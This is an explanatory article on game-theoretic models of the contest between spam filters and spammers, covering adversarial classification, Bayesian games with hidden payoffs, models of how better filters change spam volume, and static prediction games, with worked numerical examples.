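# Games between spam filters and spammers who do not know each other's payoffs

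## The filter and the spammer as players in a game

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming email into legitimate messages and spam, unsolicited bulk mail that carries advertising, fraud or malicious software. Spam makes up between 50% and 85% of the 200 billion or more emails sent each day, according to industry figures in *A review of spam email detection* by Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022). Most filters learn from past examples of spam and legitimate mail. Spammers find out what gets through and change their messages. The people who run the filter then retrain it, and the spammers change their messages again.

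Since 2004 researchers have studied this contest with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what somebody else decides. The two players in their models are the spammer and the filter, which stands for whoever sets the software's rules. Papers also call the filter the learner, defender or classifier, and the spammer the adversary, attacker or data generator. The spammer's gain from a delivered message need not equal the filter's loss, and neither side knows exactly how much the other gains or loses. Much of the theory is about what changes when a model includes this uncertainty.

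### How a filter scores a message, and why the score goes stale

*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Heckerman, Horvitz and colleagues, 1998) treated junk mail as a problem of probabilities in which some mistakes are worse than others. A filter can block a legitimate message, which is a false positive, or deliver a spam message, which is a false negative. Most people mind false positives far more, so a filter should block a message only when the probability of spam is high enough to justify the risk.

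The classic way to get that probability is naive Bayes. The filter counts how often each word appears in training sets of spam and legitimate mail. The logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail is its log-odds, which is positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. The filter adds up the log-odds of the words in a message, adds a term for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent within each class. Some filters use two thresholds to allow a third label, such as "unsure" in SpamBayes (*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, 2020).

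Under this rule, a few suspicious words can bring the probability of spam close to 1. Slashdot (2003) published an example from the programmer Paul Graham. In his mail, a message containing the word "sex" had a 0.97 probability of being spam, and one containing "sexy" had a 0.99 probability. For a message containing both, the rule gives (0.97 × 0.99) / (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01), or 99.97%.

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, thought that filters of this kind could stop spam altogether. He argued that spammers can get round any other barrier but have to deliver their message, so software that recognises the message would stop them. But naive Bayes only adds up scores for individual words, so a spammer can change the total while keeping the sales pitch. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues list the ways spammers do this: they pad the text with harmless words ("word salad"), misspell words that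 suggest spam ("Fr33 späm mesasge"), hide random text in white on a white background, or put the whole pitch into an image, where a text filter can't read it.

All this breaks an assumption that machine learning normally relies on. A trained system predicts well only if future data come from the same distribution as the training data, as Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi explain in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*. Researchers call a change in that distribution concept drift or dataset shift.

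The loss in accuracy can be large. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues trained a naive Bayes filter on Ling-Spam, a collection of messages from a linguistics mailing list and the spam that the list received. It classified 99.1% of messages correctly on that collection and between 74.5% and 81.8% on four later ones. Spammers' attempts to evade filters can't explain the whole drop, because the collections come from different mailboxes with different legitimate mail, and that difference also lowers accuracy. The same kind of filter trained on a 2010 collection scored only 51.2% on Ling-Spam, even though the spam in Ling-Spam dates from 2000 and could not have been written to evade that filter.

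Newer evidence is ambiguous in the same way. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, trained a classifier on web addresses from 2016, some of them used for phishing (tricking people into giving up information such as passwords). It caught 86.3% of the phishing addresses from 2016, 56.2% of those from 2019 and 56.9% of those from 2024, so the figures do not show a steady decline as attackers learned. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) lists both problems as reasons why spam classification remains hard: spammers adapt to the filter in use, and filters trained on one collection perform poorly on another.

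### The first game

Game theory is needed only for the part of the problem in which spammers adapt to the filter. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) distinguished this from drift. Methods for coping with drift let the data change over time, but they do not let the change depend on the filter. If spammers write their messages in response to the filter, a better filter leads to different spam, and its designer should work out in advance what that spam will look like.

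The game is between a naive Bayes filter and a spammer who may alter spam but not legitimate mail. Each player has payoffs, numbers that measure how good an outcome is for that player. In the experiments, the filter gained 1 for each message it classified correctly and lost 1 for each spam it delivered. For each legitimate message it blocked, it lost 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the run. With a penalty of 10, the filter should block a message only when the odds of spam exceed 11 to 2, a probability of about 85%. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold rises to 99.8%. The spammer gained 20 for each spam delivered, with an amount deducted for any changes.

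Each side moves once. First the spammer examines the naive Bayes filter and finds the changes that bring a message's score below the threshold with the smallest loss of payoff. If that loss is less than the 20 that delivery is worth, the spammer makes the changes, and otherwise sends the message as it is. In the simplest version the spammer can only add words, each of which lowers the payoff by 1, so the best plan is to add the words most typical of legitimate mail until the score is low enough. In other versions finding the best changes is a knapsack problem, the standard puzzle of packing the most value into a limited weight, and Dalvi and colleagues solved it approximately by rounding the log-odds to whole steps.

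The filter then responds by working out, for each incoming message, which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into it and adding up their probabilities. It also counts the message itself if the spammer would have had no reason to change it, or if no change would have been worth the effort. The total replaces the old estimate of how likely spam is to look like this. A message padded with just enough innocent words to slip under the threshold is therefore more likely to be flagged.

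On Ling-Spam, which has 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, the results with the penalty at 10 were these:

| What the spammer may do | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by the filter that expects disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add words, at equal cost | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, at a cost that rises with length | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

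Adding up to twenty words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The filter designed to anticipate this performed as well as if no mail had been altered. It also produced fewer false positives, with none in the two versions with added words, compared with 2 for naive Bayes on unaltered mail. This is because a spammer would have disguised a message that looked slightly like spam if that could be done easily, so a message left undisguised is more likely to be legitimate.

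The figure of 93 out of 481 comes from an experiment in which the spammer was a program that followed exactly the procedure the filter expected, with the same costs the filter had on record. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each player knows all of the other's payoffs and costs, and that the spammer also knows the filter's word statistics. They call this unlikely in practice and leave the case of incomplete information to future work. The figure therefore measures how much perfect knowledge of a spammer helps a filter, and does not show how well the filter would do with only a rough guess.

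The exchange also stops while the spammer still believes that the filter is ordinary naive Bayes. A spammer who knew about the new filter would disguise messages differently, and the filter would need another reply. Ideally, one would find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, meaning that each gives its player the highest payoff available against the other. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a special case, where every alteration either costs one unit or is impossible. They left the general question open, partly because there are so many possible filters. With five yes-or-no features, there are 32 possible messages and over four billion ways of dividing them into spam and non-spam.

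### A game small enough to solve

The equilibrium is easy to find if each side has only two choices. Suppose the spammer sends a message plain or disguised, and the filter is lenient or strict. A lenient filter stops only plain spam, while a strict one stops both kinds but also blocks some legitimate mail. The spammer gains 4 if the message is delivered and loses k by disguising it, where k is 1 for now. The filter loses 5 if spam is delivered, and it loses 2 by being strict, whatever the spammer does. The numbers are invented, and nothing below depends on their being realistic.

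In each cell the spammer's payoff comes first.

| | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain spam | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Disguised spam | 3, −5 | −1, −2 |

The game is non-zero-sum, so one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. Both sides do worse when disguised spam meets a strict filter than when plain spam meets a lenient one, because the spammer has spent resources on a disguise that failed and the filter has thrown away good mail. The game is also static, meaning each player chooses without seeing the other's choice.

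No cell is an equilibrium, because in each one either the filter or the spammer would do better by switching. If the filter is lenient, the spammer should disguise the spam, which earns 3 instead of 0. If the spammer disguises it, the filter should be strict, which loses 2 instead of 5. Against a strict filter, disguise wastes money, so the spammer should go back to plain spam. Against plain spam, strictness blocks good mail needlessly, so the filter should go back to being lenient.

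Dalvi and colleagues found a cycle of this kind in a repeated game, where the players play the same game many times and remember earlier rounds. The spammer added words that looked innocent. Those words then became common in spam and stopped looking innocent, so the spammer dropped them, and they began to look innocent again. The filter's average payoff kept alternating between two values.

The small game does have an equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the filter is strict with probability s. The spammer then earns 4(1 − s) − 1 on average from disguised spam and 0 from plain spam. If either were better, the spammer would always choose it, and the circle would start again. The two must therefore be equal, so s = 3/4. Suppose the spammer disguises a message with probability d. The filter loses 5d on average if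 it is lenient and 2 if it is strict, and these are equal when d = 2/5. With these probabilities, neither player can gain by changing its own strategy. The spammer earns 0 on average, the filter loses 2, and one spam message in ten gets through (the 2/5 chance that it is disguised times the 1/4 chance that the filter is lenient).

Nobody need actually roll dice. One can read 2/5 as the share of spam campaigns that use disguise.

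**In equilibrium, each player's behaviour depends on the other player's payoffs and not on its own.** The filter is strict with probability 1 − k/4 = 3/4, which depends only on the spammer's cost of disguise and value of delivery. The spammer's probability of 2/5 depends only on the filter's cost of strictness and cost of delivered spam. If the cost of disguise doubles to 2, the spammer disguises exactly as often as before, but the filter is strict half the time instead of 3/4 of the time.

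This is why not knowing the other side's payoffs harms both players. A filter needs to know k to decide how strict to be. If k is 1 but the filter believes it is 2, the filter will be strict half the time. Disguise will gain the spammer 4 × 1/2 − 1 = 1 per message, and a spammer who notices will disguise every message. The filter then loses 3.5 on average instead of 2. Similarly, a spammer who thinks the filter loses 3 by being strict, when it really loses 2, will disguise 3/5 of the time. The filter's best response is always to be strict, and the spammer loses 0.6 a message.

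### Hiding the cost of disguise

The filter may account for its own uncertainty about k. Suppose there are two sorts of spammer. Disguise costs 1 for the first sort, as before, and 5 for the second. Since 5 is more than delivery is worth, the second sort never disguises anything. Game theorists call this kind of private information the player's type. The spammer knows their own type, but the filter knows only the probability q that the spammer is the low-cost type. This probability is the prior, and it is a common prior if both players share it and know that they share it.

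The solution is now a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which every type plays a best response given the prior. The expensive type sends plain spam. If the cheap type disguises its spam with probability d, the filter faces disguised spam with probability qd and is indifferent between its two settings when 5qd = 2.

If q = 1/2, then d = 4/5, so the cheap type disguises its spam twice as often as when the filter knew its cost. The share of disguised spam across both types is still 2/5, because that is the share at which the filter is indifferent. The filter is still strict 3/4 of the time, because that rate keeps the cheap type indifferent and the cheap type's costs have not changed. The filter still loses 2 on average. If it knew which type it was facing, it would lose 2 against the cheap type and nothing against the expensive one, for an average of 1. Not knowing k therefore adds 1 to its average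 loss.

When q is below 2/5, the filter loses only 5q by being lenient, even if every cheap-type spammer disguises every message. This is less than the 2 it would lose by being strict, so the filter is always lenient. The cheap type therefore always disguises and earns 3 a message, compared with 0 above that threshold. Cheap-type spammers do best when they are rare, because the filter will not sacrifice legitimate mail to stop a few of them. Nearly 40% of all spam gets through just below the threshold, but only 10% does just above it. The filter's own losses don't jump there, because the drop in delivered spam is offset by a rise in lost legitimate mail.

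Setting q = 1 gives the game with known payoffs. Much larger models also include a game with known payoffs as a special case. For example, *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (2021) obtains the ordinary Nash equilibrium by putting the whole prior on a single value, in a spam experiment that follows a 2013 Bayesian game by Großhans and colleagues.

The outcome depends heavily on q. If the filter believes q is 0.3 when it is really 0.5, the filter stays lenient throughout and loses 2.5 on average. Replacing an unknown cost with a known probability of costs is progress, but someone still has to provide that probability.

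### What the field calls these games

Dasgupta and Collins (2019), in *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning*, place ten works under the heading "Sequential, Bayesian, Non-zero Sum Games", although few of the ten have all three properties. Nine of the ten were tested on spam.

The property these models come closest to sharing is that they are non-zero-sum, and the case for it is good. Brückner and Scheffer, whose 2011 model is on the list, argued that zero-sum models are too pessimistic because they assume a spammer who wants to hurt the filter, whereas a real one wants to sell something. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) likewise notes that the adversary's motives need not be purely antagonistic. But the label is not applied reliably. Both that paper and Dasgupta and Collins's survey classify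 the model of Dalvi and colleagues as zero-sum, although in that model a delivered spam gives the spammer a payoff of 20 and the filter −1, and a blocked legitimate message gives the filter a large negative payoff and the spammer nothing. The survey also describes both of Dalvi's players as playing a Nash equilibrium, which the original paper left open.

The other two properties get confused with each other. In a sequential game, one player moves after observing something of the other's move. Not seeing a move is different from not knowing a payoff, but Dasgupta and Collins reason that a filter which moves first needs a Bayesian game because it cannot see what the spammer will do. In the small game with k = 1, a filter that openly commits to leniency can be certain that the spammer will disguise, because it knows that disguising gives the spammer a payoff of 3 rather than 0. When a leader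 commits first and a follower responds optimally to what it sees, the outcome is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. This requires no prior when the payoffs are known, but the filter does need one when k is hidden, whoever moves first.

"Bayesian" also has a narrower use. In the classification game in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016), the sender is an attacker with probability p and otherwise an ordinary user who isn't a player in the game. The filter is uncertain about whether the sender is a spammer, not about a spammer's payoffs.

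Sorted by what they actually assume, the main kinds of model look like this:

| Kind of model | Sequential? | Bayesian? | Non-zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of how much spam gets sent, with known payoffs | Depends on the version | No | Yes |
| Static prediction games | No, both choose at once | No | Yes |
| Stackelberg prediction games | Yes, the filter commits first | No | Yes |
| Bayesian regression games | No | Yes, a prior over the spammer's costs | Yes |
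| Randomised prediction games | No | No | Yes |
| Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio | No | Only about whether the sender is a spammer | Yes |
| Signalling games | Yes, the sender moves first | Yes | Usually |
| Repeated games | Yes, from round to round | Only if a player holds beliefs about types | Usually |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Yes, the filter sees the altered message | The filter has beliefs, but there is no common prior | Yes |

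Signalling games are the closest match to the survey's heading. The sender knows their own type and chooses a message, and the filter sees the message before deciding what to do with it. The usual solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is optimal at every step given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Another candidate is the Bayesian Stackelberg game, where the filter commits first and then faces a spammer of unknown type. Zhou and colleagues built one for several kinds of attacker at once. They note that such games are more realistic but that finding the filter's best strategy in them is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

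## How better filters change the amount of spam sent when payoffs are known

In the small game of the first section, the spammer always sends one message, and the filter affects only whether the spammer disguises it. Real spammers also decide how many messages to send, and each extra one costs them very little. In 2005 several researchers published models of that decision, some of which predict that better filters lead to more spam.

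### Tuning a filter

*A Game Theoretic Model of Spam E-Mailing* (Androutsopoulos, Magirou and Vassilakis, 2005) treats spam as a game between two communities, spammers and email users. According to Techdirt's *Perfecting Spam Filtering Using Game Theory* (2005), the model assigns a cost to each kind of filter error and includes the spammers' costs and benefits. The solution predicts the strategies that the two communities will eventually adopt. It also gives the cost to users of a particular filter, as HITB's *How to beat spammers at their own game* (2005) reported. An operator can then compare filter settings by their cost after spammers have adjusted, instead of by their performance on today's mail.

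The two comparisons can give different answers, even in the small game. The strict setting stops all disguised spam but loses the filter 2 in legitimate mail. Suppose the operator replaces it with a milder setting that loses only 1 in legitimate mail but lets through 40% of disguised spam. If spammers still disguised 2/5 of their messages, as in the old equilibrium, the milder setting would lose 1 + 5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.8, which is better than 2. But disguised spam now earns the spammer 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6 even against the milder setting, while plain spam still earns nothing. Spammers therefore disguise everything, and the filter's loss rises to 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.

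Techdirt objected that costs and benefits vary between users and messages, which makes it hard to assign a single value to an error. The Register's *Boffins use HOT maths MODELS to predict spam of the future* (2013) reported that little had come of the idea by then. It also quoted a sceptic, Grooten of the security publication Virus Bulletin, who was unsure how much game theory could improve junk-mail filters.

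### Why blocking more can mean sending more

*The Effect of Filters on Spam Mail* (Reshef and Solan, 2005) examines what happens when only some users get better filters. Spammers in the model cannot tell users apart, so they send everybody the same number of messages, z. A small share of users, s, are willing to buy from spam. Such a buyer spends T dollars at most once a year and ignores each delivered message with probability p. If the filter lets through a share r of spam, the buyer makes a purchase with probability 1 − p^(rz). Each message costs d to send. Only the spammers are players in this game, and filter quality is fixed.

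With a single spammer and identical filters, the spammer keeps sending until one more message earns only what it costs:

T × s × (−ln p) × r × p^(rz) = d

When p is close to 1, −ln p is roughly the chance that a delivered message makes a sale to a buyer who hasn't bought yet. The chance that the message arrives is r, and the share of buyers who still haven't bought is p^(rz). A better filter lowers r but raises p^(rz), so the product can rise or fall.

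As an invented example, suppose one user in a hundred is a buyer, each buyer spends $100, −ln p is 0.1, and every filter lets through half of all spam. If a message costs half a cent, the spammer sends 46 to each user, of which 23 arrive, and 90% of the buyers buy something. Now suppose half the users get filters that let through only a quarter of spam. If the spammer still sent 46 messages, those users would receive 11.5, and 32% of the buyers among them would not have bought, up from 10%. One more message would be half as likely to reach them, but a buyer it reached would be about three times as likely not to have bought yet. The extra message is therefore worth more than before, so the spammer sends more.

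The result depends on the cost of sending:

| Cost per message | Sent to each user, before and after | Reaching users who keep the old filter, before and after | Reaching users with the new filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cents | 46, then 54 | 23, then 27 | 13 |
| 1 cent | 32, then 34 | 16, then 17 | 8 |
| 3 cents | 10, then 5 | 5, then 3 | 1 |

At 3 cents, the spammer facing the original filter stops while 60% of buyers still haven't bought. The better filter can add few missed sales, so it mainly makes delivery less likely.

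Reshef and Solan proved that users who improve their filters always receive less spam, even when everyone else receives more. They also proved that raising the cost of sending always lowers the total amount of spam. Each extra message is worth less than the one before, so a higher cost makes the spammer stop sooner. Once the cost exceeds what the first message is expected to earn, which is 5 cents with the old filters, nobody can profit from spam. They concluded that the cost of sending has to rise, because better filters alone would flood the internet and users who have poor filters with spam.

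One way to raise the cost of sending spam is a human interactive proof, a test that is easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters. Vassilakis, Androutsopoulos and Magirou (*A Game-Theoretic Investigation of the Effect of Human Interactive Proofs*, 2007) added such tests, used alongside filters, to the 2005 model of the two communities. They predicted that making the tests widely available would reduce the volume of spam and increase the benefit legitimate users get from email. Spammers could hire people to solve the tests, but even at 50 cents per thousand this would add $0.0005 to the cost of a message, 250 times the ordinary cost of $0.000002 given by Reshef and Solan.

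The same mechanism applies when users leave the spammers' mailing lists. *Analysis of Do-Not-Spam Registry* (Reshef and Solan, 2005) considers a list of people whom spammers agree not to contact. In the half-cent example, the spammer sends each user 54 messages after half the filters improve. If everyone with an old filter then joins the registry, the remaining users have better filters on average, and the spammer sends each of them 64 messages. If everyone with a new filter joins instead, the number falls to 46. The total falls in both cases because the spammer writes to half as many people.

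### What competition does to the result

The example has one spammer, and the effect shrinks quickly when there are more. With several spammers, Reshef and Solan divide the sales in proportion to the messages each one sends. They look for a stable configuration, in which no spammer can profit by sending slightly more or slightly less. This is a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium, because a spammer might still gain from a large change, such as quitting. There may be many stable configurations, but all have the same total number of messages.

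An extra message can now also take sales from rivals. This is worthwhile even if every buyer is certain to buy from somebody, so the total number of messages stays high whatever the filters do. At a cost of half a cent a message, two spammers together send each user 102 messages before half the filters improve and 107 afterwards. With ten spammers, the total falls slightly, from 180 to 179.5. Under Reshef and Solan's equation, improving everyone's filter equally can raise the total by at most a fraction e^(−N)/(N − 1), where N is the number of spammers. This is 14% for two spammers, 2.5% for three and 0.0005% for ten.

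In the registry paper, Reshef and Solan estimated that there were about 200 spammers, that 5% of users were buyers who spent $100 a year, that a buyer ignored 99% of delivered messages, and that the best filters let through 4% of spam. With these estimates, better filters increase the total amount of spam sent in their model, but by far too little to notice, so the prediction that filters will flood the internet with spam doesn't follow.

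The estimates also imply an oddly high volume of spam per user. Competition makes the spammers spend nearly all of their revenue, $5 per user a year, on messages that cost $0.000002 each, so each user would receive about 2.5 million messages a year, or 6,800 a day. At that rate, fewer than two million people would account for all of the 12.4 billion spam messages a day cited in *Mitigating the Tragedy of the Digital Commons* (Pavlov, Melville and Plice, 2005). The revenue figure is probably much too high, because *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) puts worldwide revenue at around $200 million a year, which 40 million users would supply at $5 each.

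### Sending variants

Eaton, MacDonald and Meriluoto (2008), in *Spam*, made a similar prediction with a different model. Their spammer has no competitors and wants to get at least one message into each target's inbox, since a second adds no sales. The filter blocks each message with probability q, so here a higher q means a better filter. If the spammer sends n variants of a message, at least one arrives with probability 1 − qⁿ. The nth variant matters only if the filter blocked all the earlier ones, so it is worth sending if qⁿ⁻¹(1 − q) is at least A, the cost of a message divided by the expected profit from reaching a target.

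Without a filter, one message is enough. With a filter that blocks half of all spam and A at 0.1, the first three variants are worth 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the fourth is worth only 0.0625. The spammer sends three, and on average 1.5 arrive. The filter has made the inbox worse. The same rule gives these figures for other filters:

| Share of spam blocked | Sent and delivered per target, A = 0.1 | Sent and delivered per target, A = 0.04 |
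|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 50% | 3 and 1.5 | 4 and 2 |
| 80% | 4 and 0.8 | 8 and 1.6 |
| 90% | 1 and 0.1 | 9 and 0.9 |
| 95% | None | 5 and 0.25 |
| 97% | None | None |

If A is above 0.25, the spammer never sends more than one message, and a filter can only help.

These are numbers per target, and the spammer also chooses how many people to target. New addresses get harder to find as the mailing list grows. A better filter lowers the profit from each address, so the spammer stops collecting them sooner. Eaton and colleagues could not say in general whether the shorter list outweighs the extra variants. When the filter is good enough that further improvement reduces the number of variants per target, the total amount of spam certainly falls.

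The prediction relies heavily on the assumption that the filter judges each variant independently. If a filter that catches one variant usually catches the others, the spammer has much less reason to send nine. Eaton and colleagues say that they are not modelling the contest between filter designers and spammers, and they hold q fixed. Reshef and Solan also hold their filters fixed, but they acknowledge that a spammer who sends more mail is easier to identify and that filters learn from the extra examples. Either effect would reduce the spammer's incentive to respond to a filter by sending more mail.

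Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash came to the opposite conclusion with an earlier model. As Eaton and colleagues describe it, a perfect filter removes every message worth less to its recipient than the effort of dealing with it. Spammers then earn less from spam, so they send less. They gain nothing by sending variants, because the filter stops them all.

Like Reshef and Solan, Eaton and colleagues favour making messages more expensive. If a filter blocks half of all spam, a charge of about half the profit from reaching a target is enough to stop the spammer completely, and if it blocks 90%, about a tenth is enough. Better filters therefore allow a smaller charge, which matters because the charge would probably fall on legitimate email too and prevent some worthwhile messages from being sent.

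### Less crowded inboxes

Filters may also help spammers by removing their competitors' messages. Pavlov and colleagues compared email users' attention to a fishery. Each spammer profits from taking more of it, and all of them suffer when it runs out. In their simulations, filtering reduced the spam reaching individual inboxes but was likely to increase the total sent. According to *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the total rises because a message that gets past a good filter lands in a nearly empty inbox, where the recipient is more likely to notice it. Sending becomes more profitable, and new spammers join until the profit disappears.

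The article supports this prediction with a December 2006 *New York Times* headline reporting that spam had doubled. But spam could also have grown because sending got cheaper, for example through hijacked computers. Some of the reported growth may not have happened. Melville, Stevens and colleagues (2006), in *Unsolicited Commercial E-Mail*, found no upward trend in spam among 47 million messages received over a year, and questioned the sampling behind media reports. Neither the headline nor the study compares spam volumes with and without a better filter, so neither tests the prediction.

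### What each side has to know

In Reshef and Solan's model, spammers maximise a profit that depends on the quality of both kinds of filter, the buyers' habits and the number of messages their rivals send. They could do this with less information, by sending slightly more or fewer messages and watching sales until a small change no longer raises profit. The spammer in Eaton and colleagues' model knows the share of messages blocked and the expected profit from reaching a target, but not exactly how the filter works or who wants the product.

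A filter operator who doesn't know the spammer's costs and profits can't tell whether a better filter will increase or reduce the amount of spam sent. In the single-spammer example, the same improvement raises the total by a sixth if sending costs half a cent and halves it if sending costs three cents. In the model with variants, blocking 90% of spam instead of 80% cuts the messages per target from four to one when A is 0.1, but raises them from eight to nine when A is 0.04. Raising the cost of sending reduces spam in both models whatever the other numbers are, but the operator still needs those numbers to work out how large a charge would stop it.

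The better filter setting also depends on how much disguise reduces the spammer's payoff. In the small game, the reduction was only 1, and the filter lost 3 with the milder setting but 2 with the strict one. If the reduction is 2, disguising a message against the milder setting gives the spammer a negative payoff, 4 × 0.4 − 2 = −0.4. In the new equilibrium, spammers disguise a third of their messages and the filter loses 1.67. It still loses 2 with the strict setting, so the milder one is now better.

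## A filter and a spammer who choose at the same time

The models of spam volume hold the filter fixed, and the small game of the first section gives it only two settings. A real filter can assign a weight to each of several hundred thousand words, and a real spammer can add or remove any of those words. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) models this larger contest as a static game, but its central proof contains an error. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) replaces the proof and builds two spam filters on the new result.

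### What each player pays

Suppose the filter learns from n old messages. It turns message i into a list of numbers xᵢ, with a 1 for every word in the vocabulary that the message contains and a 0 for every other word. The label yᵢ is +1 if the message is spam and −1 if it is legitimate. The filter chooses a list of weights w, one for each word. A message's score, written w·xᵢ, is the sum of the weights of its words, and the filter blocks the message if the score is positive.

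The other player chooses a new version of every message, x′ᵢ. Neither player can calculate its costs on future mail, which nobody has written yet, so both use the old mail as it would look after these changes. In the version that Brückner and colleagues call Nash logistic regression, the costs are:

Filter's cost = Σ aᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ w·x′ᵢ)) + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

Spammer's cost = Σ bᵢ log(1 + e^(w·x′ᵢ)) + (μ/2n) Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

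Each Σ sums over the n messages, and the logarithms are the losses. The filter's loss on a message is close to zero if the score is well on the correct side, and grows roughly in proportion to the score if it is on the wrong side. The spammer's loss is close to zero if the message gets through easily, and grows with the score if the filter blocks it. The theory requires a smooth curve, which rules out the more natural loss that jumps from 0 for a success to 1 for a failure. The weights aᵢ and bᵢ measure how much message i matters to the filter and to the spammer, and each set of weights adds up to 1.

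The last term in each cost is a penalty. The filter's penalty is proportional to ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, because large weights often reflect accidents of the training mail. The spammer's penalty is proportional to ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖², the squared distance between the old and new versions of a message, because a heavily rewritten message may no longer sell anything. The rates of these penalties are λ for the filter and μ for the spammer, and μ has the same role as k, the cost of disguise in the small game.

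The second player represents everyone who sends mail, including honest senders. In his doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games*, Brückner (2012) argues that they can be treated as one player because they all want their mail delivered and so have no conflict with each other. That is reasonable for delivery but not for sales. In Reshef and Solan's model, spammers take customers from one another, which a single merged sender can't represent.

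### Why the costs are not opposites

The filter blocks a message with a score of 2, for example. If the message is spam, the filter loses 0.13 and the sender loses 2.13. If it is legitimate, each loses 2.13. The players therefore have conflicting interests when the message is spam, but shared interests when it is legitimate.

The filter also gains nothing from the effort a spammer puts into rewriting a message, nor does the spammer gain when the filter has to use extreme weights. The two may value messages differently, too. An email provider has to store whatever it doesn't recognise as spam, so a large spam message costs it more than a small one, while the spammer may value both equally.

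A filter can instead use a minimax strategy, preparing for the changes that would hurt it most, whatever they cost the spammer. This is as pessimistic as a zero-sum model, but the Nash strategy risks being too optimistic. Brückner and Scheffer acknowledge that it can do worse than minimax against someone willing to lose money to do damage.

### An equilibrium without randomness

In the small game neither player could settle on one choice, so the equilibrium needed mixed strategies. With continuous choices, the players can settle on intermediate values. Suppose the filter looks at a single word and the only message is a spam that contains it, so x starts at 1, and let λ and μ both be 1. A filter that ignored the spammer would give the word a weight of 0.40. The spammer's best response is to lower x to 0.77, which one can read as using the word in 77% of copies. The filter then lowers the weight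 to 0.34, because the word has become a weaker sign of spam, and the spammer raises x to 0.81. The moves keep shrinking, and the players converge on a weight of 0.35 and an x of 0.80.

Brückner and colleagues proved that an equilibrium of this kind exists under fairly mild conditions. The losses must be smooth and convex, so their curves never bend downwards. The penalties must also be smooth, and must bend upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Each player's options must form a bounded range that includes its edges and has no gaps. Word lists made of zeros and ones have gaps, so in the model the spammer can use fractions of a word.

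### Why several equilibria would be dangerous

These conditions allow more than one equilibrium. Suppose the only message is an honest newsletter, and the filter looks only at how formal its style is. This feature starts at 0, and the author can make it positive (more formal) or negative (chattier). Let λ and μ both be 0.1. In one equilibrium, the filter treats formal writing as a sign of spam, with a weight of 1.48, and the author moves to −1.48. In another, the filter treats chatty writing as a sign of spam, and the author moves to +1.48. In both, the newsletter gets through and each player's cost is 0.22.

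But if the filter plays the first equilibrium and the author the second, the author writes a formal newsletter, the filter blocks formal writing, and each player's cost rises to 2.41. Both have calculated an equilibrium correctly, but not the same one. Brückner and colleagues point out that such a mismatch can make both players' costs arbitrarily high, so they think playing a Nash strategy is rational only if the equilibrium is unique. In a third equilibrium, the filter ignores style, the author doesn't change it, and each player's cost is 0.69. Brückner's thesis makes the same general point with a drawing of a game in which some equilibria are worse for both players than others.

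### When there is only one

The 2012 theorem guarantees a single equilibrium if three more conditions hold:

- The two players' losses have the same curvature at every score. Logistic losses pass this test because log(1 + e^z) and log(1 + e^(−z)) differ by exactly z, which is a straight line and has no curvature.
- The product of the penalty rates, λμ, is large enough. For Nash logistic regression it must be at least n Σ aᵢbᵢ, which equals 1 if all messages matter equally.
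- Either both players give every message the same importance, or the cost of rewriting one message does not depend on how the others change.

The condition on λμ matters most to someone building a filter. If disguising spam takes little effort, μ is small, and the builder has to keep the filter's weights small to guarantee a unique equilibrium. In the newsletter example, λμ is only 0.01. The condition is stricter than necessary, though, since the extra equilibria in that example disappear once λμ reaches 1/4.

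The proof treats each altered message as a separate player. It takes the slope of each player's cost with respect to that player's own choice, multiplies each slope by a suitable positive constant, and puts the results in a list g. Suppose there were two equilibria, P and Q. At P nobody gains by moving towards Q, so g(P)·(Q − P) ≥ 0. Likewise, g(Q)·(P − Q) ≥ 0. Adding the two gives (g(Q) − g(P))·(Q − P) ≤ 0. If this quantity is positive for any two different points, there cannot be two equilibria.

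To show that, Brückner and colleagues split the matrix of g's derivatives into a sum of three parts. The first contains the curvature of the losses and can't be negative if the two curvatures match. The second compares the penalties with the slopes of the losses and is positive if λμ is large enough. The third is the remaining curvature from the penalties, which is never negative.

The 2009 theorem had no condition on λμ, but it required the filter's loss to rise with the score whenever the spammer's falls, and to fall whenever the spammer's rises. Its proof showed that certain matrices had positive eigenvalues and concluded that their sum was positive in the sense needed. Kanzow, a mathematician who then joined the project, noticed that this doesn't follow. The sum of two such matrices may not have positive eigenvalues, and even positive eigenvalues are not enough if the matrix isn't symmetric.

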